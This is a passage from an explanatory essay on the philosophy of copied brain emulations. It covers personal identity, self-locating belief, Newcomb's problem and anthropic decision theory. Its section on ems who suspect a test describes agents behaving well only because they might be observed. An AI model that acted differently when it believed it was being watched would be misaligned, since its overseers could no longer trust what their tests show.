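One design makes the agent's values depend only on its own perceptions. Dai's example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns about its surroundings and seeks reward. Two copies of such an agent apply the same formula to different streams of experience, so each wants its own stream to go well and is indifferent to the other's. This is the egoist in the example above, who hopes for giving beforehand and takes afterwards. A commenter finds human selfishness of this kind hardly mysterious, since each of us is "plumbed into" only one nervous system and feels only its pleasures and pains. (AIXI itself could not even consider the problem. Another commenter points out that it models the whole universe as computable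 and is not computable itself, so it cannot find itself in its own picture of the world.)

Another design gives the agent a fixed goal for the world that includes a detailed description of the agent as it was when built. Copying such an agent causes no conflict, whatever the description contains. If it lists only memories and character traits, both copies fit it, and each wants pleasure for both. If it also mentions machine A, both copies want pleasure for the em on A, and the copy on B would give up its own pleasure for the other's sake. These values are agent-neutral, even though they single out a particular individual. Dai doubts that humans start out this way, because nobody is born with a detailed self-description in the brain.

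The remaining design has values that narrow with experience. The agent begins by caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing. Right after copying, two such ems still care about each other fully because they have observed all the same things. They stop when their experiences first differ, for example when an offer appears on only one em's screen. An employer could prevent this by giving them identical inputs, but would then be paying two ems to do the same work.

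Dai objects that agents whose values depend on perception, or narrow with experience, are not reflectively consistent, meaning that by their own standards they would do better to become a different kind of agent. The usual illustration is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands tails, she asks the agent for a small payment. If it lands heads, she gives the agent a large sum, but only if she predicts that it would have paid on tails. Before the toss, the agent wants to be someone who pays. Once it sees tails, paying can no longer benefit it, so it refuses. Dai offers the copying example as an easier way to see the objection. The agent that would have seen heads corresponds to the copy on machine B, whose gains no longer matter to the one that has to choose.

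Dai thinks it plausible that humans are one of these two inconsistent kinds of agent, or that they once were and have since fixed their values in place. If they still are, a human em would inherit the inconsistency. Copying would expose it, whereas a person who never meets a copy of herself has little chance to notice it.

### Why a selfish em would want unselfish copies

How much a copy must care about the other before it will give something up for it depends on the stakes. Suppose a copy counts each unit of the other's pleasure as *w* units of its own, so that *w* is 0 for a complete egoist and 1 for a copy that values both equally. In Dai's example, the copy with the choice gives if 2*w* > 1, so *w* must be above ½. In Ruth's prisoner's dilemma, where a copy gives up one hour to send three, even a copy that follows causal decision theory will cooperate if *w* is above ⅓.

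Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, asks what the em, before it is copied, would want *w* to be. He imagines an em, A, that cares only about its own future selves and not about its "copy-siblings", the other ems made from the same ancestor. If A creates B and C and cares equally about them, Shulman argues, A's preferences are likely to be best satisfied if B and C care equally about each other.

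Suppose that B can give up *c* units of pleasure so that C gets *b*, and that B gives C's pleasure *w* times the weight of its own. A wants B to do this whenever *b* is greater than *c*, and B does it whenever *wb* is greater than *c*. These conditions always agree only if *w* is 1, which means that B values C's pleasure equally with its own. If *w* were ½, B would refuse to give up 1 unit so that C could have 1.5, though A would have wanted it to. If *w* were 2, B would give up 1 unit so that C could have only 0.6, which A would not have wanted.

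So a thoroughly selfish em can have a selfish reason to make its copies unselfish towards each other. But the argument assumes that A cares equally about its copies, B and C. A selfish em will do so only if it regards both copies as its own future, and philosophers disagree about whether it should.

### When one person becomes two

Before anyone wrote about ems, philosophers discussed a case called fission, in which a surgeon puts each half of a person's brain into a new body and both halves go on working. Merricks (1997), in *Fission and Personal Identity over Time*, quotes the possible outcomes that Derek Parfit listed in 1971 when he imagined this happening to him: he does not survive, he survives as one of the two people, or he survives as both, with two bodies and a divided mind. Parfit rejected all three and denied that every question about personal identity must have a true answer.

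He thought people should care instead about what he called Relation R, which Shulman quotes as psychological connectedness, continuity or both, "with the right cause". Connectedness means direct links between a person at different times, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention. Continuity means overlapping chains of strong connectedness, which can join an old woman to a childhood she has mostly forgotten.

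Parfit argues that Relation R, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. If only one half of the brain had survived the operation, the patient would have had everything that matters in ordinary survival. The survival of the other half does not weaken the patient's relation to the person with the first half, so the patient's relation to each of the two people contains everything that matters. But two different people cannot both be identical to one earlier person, so identity cannot be what matters.

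On this view Ruth should care about both copies as she cares about her own future, and should hope that the one with the choice gives. The view gives the copies much less reason to care about each other, because neither will remember the other's morning or carry out the plans the other makes that afternoon. They are connected only through the past they share. Relation R therefore justifies the pattern in Dai's example, in which the original cares fully about both copies beforehand and the copies care little or not at all about each other afterwards. One could extend the relation to include chains that run from one copy back to Ruth and forward to the other. A copy could then regard the other's survival as its own, which would matter a great deal to a copy about to be ended.

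David Lewis agreed with Parfit that Relation R is important but also wanted to keep the common-sense idea that people care about identity. He proposed that two people were there all along. They share all their stages, or short segments of life, before the fission and have separate ones afterwards. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, compares them to two roads that run together until a fork.

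Parfit objected that this gets the desire to survive wrong. Suppose one of the two people dies soon after the fission and the other lives for many years. The one who dies wanted to live on, and it seems no comfort that someone who once shared his stages does. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, answers that the one who dies could not have had a wish for himself alone. Before the fission, a single shared stage does the thinking for both people, so it cannot want one thing for one of them and something else for the other. It can have only a plural wish, either that at least one of them survives or that both do.

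Lewis thinks people ordinarily want something closer to the weaker wish, for at least one survivor. If the one who died had mainly wished for both to survive, then so had the one who lived, and his wish went unfulfilled too. Yet he clearly got what matters in survival. Lewis also borrows a kind of insurance from a Justin Leiber novel, in which a company periodically records a customer's mind and, after a fatal accident, plays the latest recording into a new body. Anyone who would be fairly satisfied with this policy mainly has the weaker wish. An em with archive copies would have much the same insurance.

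If people do not expect the fission, Lewis says, they may think "let me survive", but the "me" in that thought does not pick out either of them. This explains why Ruth's selfish wants change when the technician copies her. Before the copying, two people share the same thought, so it cannot favour either. Afterwards each copy thinks for itself, and "me" refers to one person. Lewis's account gives the copies no selfish reason to help each other, since they were always two people. An em with only the weaker wish would not be generous to the other copy either, because that wish is fulfilled as long as one copy survives, however miserable the other may be.

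Others think that people do not survive as their copies. Wang (2026) argues that consciousness is inseparable from the concrete conditions in which it is realised, so reproducing its structure cannot transfer it. If an upload is conscious, its consciousness belongs to "it" and no longer to "me". Wang is writing about uploading, but someone could take the same view of copying an em. If the technician ends the original and starts two copies, and Ruth expects to survive as neither, she has no selfish preference between taking and giving, and no selfish reason to prepare the copies for the choice. But the copies are no less selfish because of her theory. Each wakes up with Ruth's wants, and the one with the choice still takes its unit.

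If the original keeps running on machine A and the only new em is on B, Ruth may expect to be only the em on A. When the em on A has the choice, she wants it to take 1 unit, and she still wants that after the copying, so her preference never reverses. When the em on B has the choice, she hopes it will give her the 2 units, but it takes 1 unit for itself, as any selfish stranger might.

### Chalmers on BioDave and DigiDave

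*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) describes a similar case. Someone uploads a man named Dave without destroying his brain, which leaves BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. BioDave will naturally think that he is Dave and that Dave's friends and possessions are his. DigiDave remembers the same friends and earning Dave's money.

This case supports a pessimistic argument about uploading. If Dave does not survive as DigiDave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see why he would survive as DigiDave once BioDave's brain is destroyed. One reply is that a person survives as whoever continues him most closely, so DigiDave becomes Dave only if BioDave is gone. Chalmers notes that some will dislike having their survival depend on whether somebody else exists. He thinks the best reply for an optimist is to treat the case as fission and say that Dave survives as both, though this leaves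 the awkward question of who gets Dave's possessions.

In the opposing argument, one per cent of Dave's brain is replaced each month with circuits that work the same way. It is hard to believe that any one replacement kills him, so he seems to survive all hundred. If he does, it is unclear why replacing everything at once would kill him. Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading.

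He is also unsure whether there is a deep fact about survival that is not settled even by all the physical and mental facts about people at particular times. If there is, he thinks someone whose stream of consciousness splits in two can reasonably be said to survive as both later people. The alternative, which he calls deflationary, is that there are only various biological, causal and psychological relations between earlier and later people. Each relation gives some reason to care about the later person, but none has absolute weight.

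The deflationary view leaves the most room for a *w* between 0 and 1. Two em copies have a common origin and, at first, the same character, but neither continues the other's stream of experience. An em could reasonably give some weight to what they share and still put itself first. Chalmers similarly says that if he died, the survival of an imaginary molecule-for-molecule twin might be some consolation, but from a selfish point of view it would be much worse than surviving himself. He also allows that a biological link to Dave may give BioDave a slightly better claim to be Dave. Two ems that start from the same file on the same kind of machine don't differ in this way, so neither could claim Ruth's savings on that basis.

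### What philosophers think about survival

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, professional philosophers answered one question about a teletransporter, which destroys the traveller's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere from new matter, and another about replacing a person's brain with a digital emulation. The table shows the percentage of those answering who accepted or leaned towards each view.

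| | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, new matter | 35.2 | 40.1 | 24.8 |
| Brain replaced by a digital emulation | 27.5 | 54.2 | 18.4 |

People's answers depend heavily on their theories of identity. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, 67 per cent of those who held a psychological view said the traveller survives teletransportation, compared with 12 per cent of those who held a biological view. The psychological view was the most popular in 2020, with about 44 per cent support, so many of its supporters probably doubt that they would survive uploading.

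These figures are weak evidence of how copies would treat each other, because in both questions the original is gone and there is only one successor. Shulman points out that the teletransporter question concerns a person's descendants and leaves out copy-siblings. Philosophers who expect to survive teletransportation might still refuse to give up a pleasant evening for a duplicate in the next room.

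The first ems would also be an unusual group, because people who think that uploading is death would presumably be slow to volunteer, at least while healthy. Shulman expects the best candidates for emulation to combine productivity with suitable values and views about identity. Ems might therefore be much more willing than the philosophers in the survey to regard a copy as the same person.

### Binding oneself, rewinding one's values and identifying with every copy

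An em that expects conflict with its copies could try to prevent it by binding them in advance. Ruth might sign a contract under which a copy that takes the 1 unit forfeits something worth more. Even a completely selfish copy with the choice would then give. Such a contract works only for choices that somebody can check, and a selfish copy will look for ways around it.

Changing her values before the copying would be more reliable, because the copies would then not want to evade the arrangement. But if engineers understand brains as poorly as Hanson assumes, they could not directly set *w* to 1. Shulman suggests a method that requires less understanding. Engineers could train many copies in different ways, test how they behave, and use the best as the starting point for the next round.

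Who benefits would depend on when an em trains itself to care about its copies. Suppose that the technician copies Ruth on Monday, before she has made any preparations, and that the two copies are selfish towards each other. On Tuesday the em on A learns that the technician will soon copy it again, and it trains itself to care about all its future copies. Those copies will care about one another but not about the em on B, because the em on A had no selfish reason to include it. The two Monday copies could still make a deal to include each other's descendants. Without a deal, Ruth's descendants would divide into groups that care only about their own members, depending on when each branch did its training.

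Dai expects an AI whose values narrow with experience to freeze them as they stand, since that would be the best way to achieve what it currently values. A human might act differently. Dai observes that people judge their values and ways of deciding partly by something other than those values and ways of deciding, something less well understood that Dai calls "normativity" or "philosophy". An em might therefore conclude that it was a mistake to let an observation such as "I am the em on A" change what it cared about, and try to return to its earlier values.

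If the em on A rewound its values to what they were just before the copying, it would care about both copies again and would give the 2 units. But if learning which copy one is should not narrow one's concern, it is unclear why learning which human being one is should have. Dai notes that an agent that rewinds its values to before its first observation is no longer selfish at all. An em that wanted to be generous to its copies and selfish towards everyone else would need some reason to rewind to just before the copying and no further.

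Loading a file saved before the copying would not solve the problem either, because it contains both Ruth's earlier values and whatever made them change. Once the restored em learned that it was the one with the choice, its concern would narrow again. To prevent this, the em would have to change how it responds to such news, and its selfish values give it no reason to do that once it has the choice. Dai leaves open whether people should freeze their selfish values, rewind them, or keep an inconsistent way of deciding because they value deciding in a way that is not too alien.

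An em could also try to think of itself as all of its copies. Updateless decision theory, which Dai proposed, makes this idea precise. An agent that follows it picks the policy that would have looked best before it observed anything, and follows that policy whatever it sees. *Another attempt to explain UDT* sums up the attitude as "You're all your copies at once." If Ruth's copies reason this way and count the pleasure of both equally, a policy of giving is worth 2 and a policy of taking is worth 1. So the em on A gives, even though it knows it is on A.

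This result depends partly on the equal weights. Updateless decision theory keeps an agent's concern from narrowing as it learns more, but it does not determine how wide that concern is initially. An em whose fixed goal was pleasure for whoever runs on machine A could follow the theory perfectly and still take the 1 unit.

The em's feelings may also be slow to match its theory of who it is. Even if the em on A sincerely believes that it is both copies, it will remember what it gave up for each gift but never feel the benefit of the 2 units it gives away. Since people tend to repeat what has been pleasant for them, an em that learns as a human does might become less generous over time without changing its mind about who it is.

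## An em cannot tell whether it is the original or a copy

Ruth has always run on machine A. One night the technician pauses her, copies her file to machine B, and in the morning starts both copies in identical virtual bedrooms. A note by each bed describes the copying but doesn't say which machine the reader is on. The copying does not change Ruth's program or her values, but both copies wake up with her old belief that she is on machine A.

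Both copies read the same note in the same state of mind, so if they revise the belief, they will do so in the same way. Each might come to think that she could well be on machine B. If they have heard that B's owner mistreats ems, both might then try to escape, which Ruth had no reason to do the night before.

*Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) gives the best-known example of this kind. Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth, when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force has created a duplicate of him, Dup, who is in a replica of the battlestation reading the same message. The Force will torture Dup unless Dup surrenders within ten minutes.

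Dr. Evil does not care what happens to his duplicates, so he has no reason to surrender if he stays certain that he is Dr. Evil. But if he thinks he may be Dup, surrendering may save him from torture. Elga argues that he should consider the two possibilities equally likely and should therefore surrender. Under causal decision theory (CDT), he should also surrender if he considers them equally likely and fears torture enough, because if he is Dup, surrendering will cause the Force to treat him well.

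### Elga's argument for equal credence

Elga begins with O'Leary, who is locked in the boot of his car overnight. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at one, he can't conclude that it is one o'clock just because he remembers no earlier waking, since he would remember none at two either. Similarly, Dr. Evil can't use his memories of his evil childhood to work out who he is, because Dup has them too. Elga thinks he can trust them as a record of what happened to Dr. Evil, but not as evidence that it happened to him.

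"Which machine am I running on?" is a clearer question for an em than "Am I the original?" On a view like Parfit's, both copies continue the earlier Ruth, so their memories of her childhood need not mislead either of them. But neither copy can tell from those memories which machine she is running on.

Elga's general principle, Indifference, gives equal credence to any two situations that belong to the same possible world and feel exactly the same from the inside. He says the principle would be absurd without the same-world condition, because people would have to think themselves as likely to be brains in vats as to be who they seem to be. Because of this condition, Ruth can use Indifference to divide her credence between machines if the technician copied her, but not to work out how likely it is that he did.

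To argue for equal credence, Elga imagines that researchers duplicate a sleeping man called Al and also toss a biased coin, which has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads. The coin has no effect on the duplication. In the morning both men wake, unsure who they are and how the coin landed. Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe:

1. His credence in heads should be 10 per cent, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
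2. If he found out that he was Al, it should still be 10 per cent, because the coin has nothing to do with who he is.
3. If he found out instead that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, it should again be 10 per cent.

Let *x* be his credence that he is Al. By the first two claims, his credence in "heads, and I am Al" is 0.1*x*, and his credence in "tails, and I am the duplicate" is 0.9(1 − *x*). The third claim then requires that

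0.1*x* / (0.1*x* + 0.9(1 − *x*)) = 0.1

which is true only if *x* is ½.

Elga defends the third claim, which he knows is the controversial one, with a variant in which only one man wakes. If the coin lands heads, the researchers wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma. If it lands tails, they do the reverse. Al goes to sleep worried, because he has a 90 per cent chance of ending up in a coma. If whoever wakes should trust his memories of being Al, he should be relieved to have escaped the coma, however the coin landed. Elga thinks this must be wrong, since Al knew all along that somebody would wake feeling just like this. He concludes that waking is no evidence about the coin, so whoever wakes should keep his credence in heads at 10 per cent.

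### Whether the argument is circular

Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that waking is no evidence about the coin only if Al already thinks he is equally likely to be either man. Suppose he starts out 90 per cent sure of being Al. When he learns that only one man has woken, either the coin landed heads and he is Al (0.1 × 0.9), or it landed tails and he is the duplicate (0.9 × 0.1). These are equally likely, so his credence in heads should rise from 10 to 50 per cent. The three show that Al can start with any credence in being Al without contradicting himself, and that reasoning through the coma case only leads him back to that credence. They therefore regard Elga's argument as circular, although they think equal credence is a reasonable default.

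Elga replied by email that the reasoning is not circular if one accepts the third claim as a premise because it is believable in its own right. Azhar and colleagues agree about the logic but do not find the claim believable in its own right.

Marcoci (2018) argues in *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil* that Elga makes the kind of mistake people make in the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door that doesn't hide it. Many contestants stay with their first choice because they think the prize is equally likely to be behind either closed door, but switching wins two times out of three. They overlook how the host's choice depended on where the prize was. Al would make a similar mistake if he overlooked how his being awake depended on both the coin and who he is.

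Weatherson objected in 2005 that Elga fails to distinguish risk from uncertainty. As Azhar and colleagues summarise the objection, a coin with known odds is a risk, so there is good reason to give heads a particular credence. But Al's identity is a matter of uncertainty, and there may be no precise credence he is justified in having about it. In the coma case, knowing how the coin landed would settle who Al is, and vice versa, so the coin becomes uncertain too. Weatherson suggests that Al's credence in heads might then be a range of numbers.

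In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) sees no reason why a credence that is right in the coma case, where only one man wakes, should carry over to the case where both wake. In the coma case, an onlooker can wonder which man woke, and the odds of the coin give an answer. When both wake, an onlooker who knows all the physical facts has nothing left to wonder about, and only the two men themselves can ask "Which one am I?"

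None of these objections gives Ruth a reason to favour machine A. Equal credence is still a sensible default for her, but Elga has not proved that departing from it is irrational.

Elga is uneasy that his reasoning would have let Dr. Evil protect himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same mental state as his own and each due for torture if it surrendered. On reading the message, he would think he was probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and he could respond with millions. Ems would need only spare hardware and a file to copy for such a race. Hanson expects ems to want reliable records of their copy history, and an em who could check such a record would know which copy she was. But anyone who controlled everything she saw could forge the record.

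### A simulation of Ruth in Newcomb's problem

An em's beliefs about which copy it is can lead causal decision theory (CDT) to recommend acts that it would otherwise reject, such as taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. The predictor might forecast Ruth's choice by running a copy of her and watching what it does, so Ruth would have to consider whether she is that copy.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out what follows if she gives a credence of 0.5 to being the simulation. If she is the simulation, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put the million in the real one. If she is the real Ruth, it costs her $1,000. Taking only the opaque box is therefore better by

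0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

and CDT recommends it. Her credence need not be anywhere near a half. Any credence above 1 in 1,001 is enough, so the dispute over Elga's principle hardly matters here.

It does matter whether the simulation cares about the real Ruth's money. Cooper and colleagues assume that every instance of the agent has the same values over final outcomes, so a million dollars for the real Ruth counts as a gain for the simulation too. If the simulated Ruth instead has agent-relative values and wants money only for herself, she gets nothing whatever she does. The $1,000,000 then drops out of the expected-value calculation, and if Ruth's credence that she is the simulation is 0.5, taking both boxes is better by $500. If she counts each dollar of the real Ruth's as *w* dollars of her own, then at the same credence she takes only the opaque box when *w* is above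 1/1,000, so she needs to care only very slightly about the real Ruth's money.

Ruth's prisoner's dilemma works the same way. A selfish Ruth who follows CDT and does not know which machine she is on will still defect, because defecting gains an hour for whichever em she is. But suppose both copies want hours off only for the em on A. Cooperating then gives the em on A one hour less if Ruth is on A, and three hours more if she is on B. If she thinks the two machines equally likely, cooperating is better on average by 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 hour.

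### How far the method extends

A predictor who is right only 75 per cent of the time could also be using a simulation. Cooper and colleagues model her as tossing a fair coin. On heads, she decides at random whether to fill the opaque box. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes just that box. Philosophers disagree about what probability the agent should give to being the simulation. "Halfers" keep the agent's credence in tails at ½ and split it equally between being the real agent and being the simulation, which gives ¼. "Thirders" give equal credence to being the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, and the simulation after tails, which gives ⅓. CDT recommends taking only the opaque box on either view, with an expected gain over taking both boxes of $249,250 for halfers and about $332,667 for thirders.

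More generally, they ask when an agent who follows CDT can endorse the policy she would have wanted to commit to in advance, if she knew how other agents' choices depended on hers. A policy passes CDT's test if an agent who expects every instance of herself to follow it sees no causal advantage in deviating. Piccione and Rubinstein had already shown in 1997 that, when the only other agents are exact copies, the best policy always passes for an agent with thirder beliefs.

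Cooper and colleagues extend this result to agents who resemble the decision-maker without being exact copies, whether or not those agents actually simulate anyone. They describe the resemblance with a function from her probability of each act to the other agent's probabilities. If that function is a polynomial with no negative coefficients, she can treat the other agent as running a fixed number of simulations of her and acting on the results. If it is merely continuous, simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes. If it is differentiable, meaning that it has a definite slope everywhere, they prove that the best policy always passes given suitable beliefs about which instance one is.

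But bad policies can also pass. Suppose two copies share a goal and achieve 3 units of it if both press a button, 1 unit if neither does, and nothing if only one does. Always pressing is best, but never pressing also passes, because a copy who expects the other not to press would only do harm by pressing. In a more extreme example from Cooper and colleagues, a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a probability of about 0.36 passes even though it is the worst policy available. The test is whether the expected result slopes upwards in any direction, and the slope is zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum.

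The method can fail if the other agent's behaviour changes abruptly. For example, a predictor might fill the box for someone certain to leave the thousand but not for someone who would leave it with a probability of 0.999. Cooper and colleagues prove that, in at least one problem with such an abrupt change, the best policy fails under any reasonable beliefs. They count beliefs as reasonable if they give some credence to being each exact copy that might exist and none to being in a situation that could not arise. They must also assume that the instances randomise independently. Copies break that assumption if they draw random numbers from the same list, as the two Ruths did in their game.

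Labels cause another difficulty. If one twin wears red shoes and the other blue, a twin who sees that hers are red will normally be certain that she is not the other. The method relies on uncertainty about which twin she is, and she then has none, even if they still reason alike. Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem by letting an agent give some credence to being someone who sees something different. That is hard to accept for an em whose screen reads "You are copy A".

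### What a bet reveals

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tries to find the right decision without settling these credences. His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which has a version with copies. Suppose the technician tosses a fair coin while Ruth is paused. One copy wakes if the coin lands heads, and two wake in identical rooms if it lands tails. Each copy who wakes can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails.

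A thirder gives tails a credence of ⅔ on waking, and a halfer gives it ½. Armstrong instead considers what Ruth would want before the toss, when everyone agrees that tails has a probability of ½. She knows that any copies will all make the same choice. If they buy at a price of *x* pounds and she cares about their total winnings, she expects

½ × 2(1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2

so she wants them to buy at any price below ⅔. If she cares about their average winnings, she expects

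½ × (1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = ½ − *x*

so she wants them to buy only below ½. She can commit herself to the right price before the toss, and copies who share her values will have no reason to depart from it. If nobody existed beforehand to make the commitment, Armstrong assumes that the copies should choose as if someone had.

The average depends on whom it includes. If Ruth averages over her copies and nine friends whom the bet does not affect, she wants the copies to pay up to about 65 pence. One extra copy then makes little difference to the size of the group, so using the average gives nearly the same answer as using the total.

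For selfish copies, the price depends on what counts as oneself. Suppose that on heads a second fair coin decides whether the only em runs on machine A or on machine B, so each of these cases has a probability of ¼. An em that Armstrong calls physically selfish cares only about the em on its own machine. If that is machine A, its expected gain is

¼(−*x*) + ¼(0) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − ¾*x*

and it pays up to ⅔. The zero is for the case in which only the em on B wakes. One might object that an em who is awake can rule out the case in which it never woke. But leaving that case out does not change the price, because tails is still twice as likely as the remaining heads case.

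A psychologically selfish em also cares only about itself on tails, but on heads it cares about whichever em wakes. Its expected gain is

¼(−*x*) + ¼(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*) = ½ − *x*

and it pays up to ½.

The results for selfish copies need an extra assumption, because these copies want different outcomes and Ruth cannot rely on shared values to commit them all to a price. Armstrong assumes that agents should choose alike in any two situations that offer the same possible combinations of choices and the same payoffs. He admits that a causal decision theorist could object, because the assumption treats the copies' choices as linked.

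Armstrong proposes anthropic decision theory to cover agents who are not identical. An agent who follows it looks for "self-confirming linkings", which are beliefs about how the agents' choices are connected that come true if all of them hold the belief. For two copies in a prisoner's dilemma, "We will choose alike" qualifies because both will then cooperate, but "We will choose differently" doesn't, because both would act on it in the same way and make it false. The copies may also differ slightly, with each having an even chance of finding the ticket pretty and valuing it at 5 pence more. If they care about total winnings, they can still rely on choosing alike when the price is below ⅔ of a pound or more than 5 pence above that, but not in between. Armstrong says only that agents gain by following the theory, not that it is the ideal one.

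An employer who watches Ruth's copies sees only the price they pay, and several combinations of beliefs, decision rules and values can lead to the same price.

| Credence in tails | Decision rule | Winnings that count | Pays up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅔ | CDT | Her own | ⅔ |
| ½ | EDT | Total of all copies | ⅔ |
| ½ | CDT | Her own | ½ |
| ½ | EDT | Average of all copies | ½ |
| ⅔ | EDT | Total of all copies | ⅘ |

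The copy in the last row counts the second copy twice, once in her credence and once in her winnings. So she would buy a ticket at 75 pence, even though Ruth would have expected, before the toss, to lose 12.5 pence on it.

Armstrong concludes that one cannot work out such an agent's probabilities or her decision theory separately from what she does. Other tests might help, such as the game in which the second copy's buttons do nothing, which would show how much the first copy values the second's gain. But each copy in that game knows which one she is. Dai's designs for selfish agents showed that this knowledge can itself narrow what an em cares about, so the result might not apply to a copy who is still unsure.

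### Whether every copy counts the same

Elga and Armstrong both count copies one by one. That makes sense only if two computers running the same mind produce two experiences rather than one. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that they produce two. If they produced only one, making a second copy of a brain in severe pain would add no pain and do no harm. And if the universe is infinite, every possible brain state probably occurs somewhere already, so nobody could cause any pain.

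Bostrom also argues that we need to count identical experiences separately to learn from evidence. In a big enough universe, some observers will misread the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 3.1 kelvin. We can trust our own reading of 2.7 because correct readings are far more common than wrong ones. If identical experiences counted only once, correct readings would no longer count as more common.

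In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind, to find out when one experience becomes two. Someone slides an insulating sheet lengthwise through every wire and component, then pulls the two halves apart. Bostrom thinks the second experience begins when the sheet goes in, because each half could then respond independently to different inputs. So thicker wires would not make an em count for more, but two insulated circuits that each ran the whole mind would count as two. Duplicating individual components would not be enough, since a single component computes too little to have an experience. He also concludes that unreliable or partly parallel hardware can produce a fractional number of identical experiences.

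This could affect Ruth's beliefs about where she is. If machine A runs her on two insulated circuits and machine B runs her on one, and she considers each of the three experiences equally likely to be hers, she should be ⅔ confident that she is on A.

Differences in speed raise the question of whether an em should count ems, moments of experience or physical time when it estimates which machine it is on. Suppose machine B runs twice as fast as machine A, and the em on each lives through the same subjective hour with no clock in sight. Each machine has one em and the same number of moments, so counting either gives each machine a credence of ½. Counting physical time gives A a credence of ⅔, because each moment lasts twice as long there.

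Suppose that both machines run for one physical hour, and that each em forgets every minute as it passes, so neither knows how long it has been awake. The em on B has two hours of experience and the em on A has one. Counting ems or physical time gives a probability of ½ for each machine, while counting moments of experience gives ⅔ for B. Elga's principle applies to a person at a particular time, which is how it covers O'Leary's two wakings, so counting ems alone would not satisfy it. But all his examples involve minds that run at the same speed, so they don't show whether to measure time by the clock or by the em's experience.

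Another possible rule gives more weight to copies that are easier to describe. A copy's weight depends on the length of the shortest computer program that picks it out of its world, and halves with each extra bit. Suppose one copy runs on a lone machine on the roof and 1,024 run in a rack in the basement, and that "the roof" and "the rack" take equally long to specify. Picking out one machine in the rack takes 10 more bits, so each copy there gets 1/1,024 of the weight of the copy on the roof. A copy should then assign a probability of ½ to being on the roof, compared with 1/1,025 if all copies counted equally. Under this rule, Dr. Evil would gain much less from filling his battlestation with brains. But a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and it is unclear which language an em should use.

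Adlam denies that any such rule is rationally required. In her example, experimenters make five copies of a sleeper and destroy her original body. They assign the copies the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random, keep them in comas for a year, and feed each in proportion to her number. The copies wake with different masses, and each must bet on her own number before she can learn anything about her body. Since they are in the same mental state, they all place the same bet. If they want the largest total winnings, they should bet on 1, because two of them will win. If they weight each copy's winnings by her mass, they should bet on 10, because that copy outweighs the two numbered 1 combined.

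Adlam concludes that, for practical purposes, a person's credences about which copy she is work as a "caring measure", which shows how much she values each copy's winnings. Experience can correct beliefs about a coin, since someone who bets at the wrong odds will lose money over many tosses. But no physical process assigns a person to one copy rather than another, so there are no such odds for her to discover.

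One reply, which Adlam takes from the philosopher David Builes, is that a person who could be any of several copies who all feel the same has no reason to think one more likely than another. Adlam answers that this assumes copies are the right units to compare. The person also has no reason to favour one kilogram of copy over another, and giving each kilogram equal credence would give more credence to heavier copies.

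Adlam's view is harder to accept for threats than for bets. It would allow Dr. Evil to give no weight to the possibility that he is Dup and refuse to surrender. Dup would reason the same way, and the Force would torture him. Adlam could say that Dup had made no mistake in reasoning. But Dr. Evil wants to avoid being tortured himself, and deciding to care less about Dup would not make him safer if he turned out to be Dup.

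### Ems who suspect a test

An employer could use an em's uncertainty about whether she is in a simulation. Hanson expects ems to agree to spend some of their time in simulations that they cannot distinguish from reality. An em in an unusual situation would then suspect that it was a simulation, and he thinks this suspicion would make ems especially loyal and reliable in such situations.

Suppose Ruth finds an unguarded account from which she could take $100,000. If the account is real, nobody will notice. If it is a test, taking the money will lose her a job that is worth $50,000 to her. If Ruth is selfish, she will leave the money alone when she thinks the probability of a test is above ⅔. An employer who ran nine tests for every real lapse in security could raise her estimate to 0.9, if she gave equal weight to all ten situations. She would then leave the money alone even though she was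 no more honest than before, and her employer might mistake her suspicion for loyalty.

Unlike the simulation in Newcomb's problem, this test can influence a complete egoist, because the em who takes the money is the one who loses her job. It would not deter an egoist if the employer ran every test on a temporary copy who was due to end that evening anyway. She would have nothing to lose in a test, so she would take the money in case the situation was not a test. Tests on temporary copies would deter Ruth only if she cared about what her employer would do to her other copies.

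## An em is moved to different hardware, or copied with errors

In Ruth's game, both copies ran identical files on the same kind of machine. Suppose instead that machine B has chips of a different design that round numbers differently, or that copying errors left a few faults in B's file. The technician tells both copies this and puts them back in the rooms with the two buttons. They can no longer be certain that they will press the same button. A copy who relies on the match has to ask how likely a match is, and how likely it must be for cooperating to make sense.

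### Copying a file and running it

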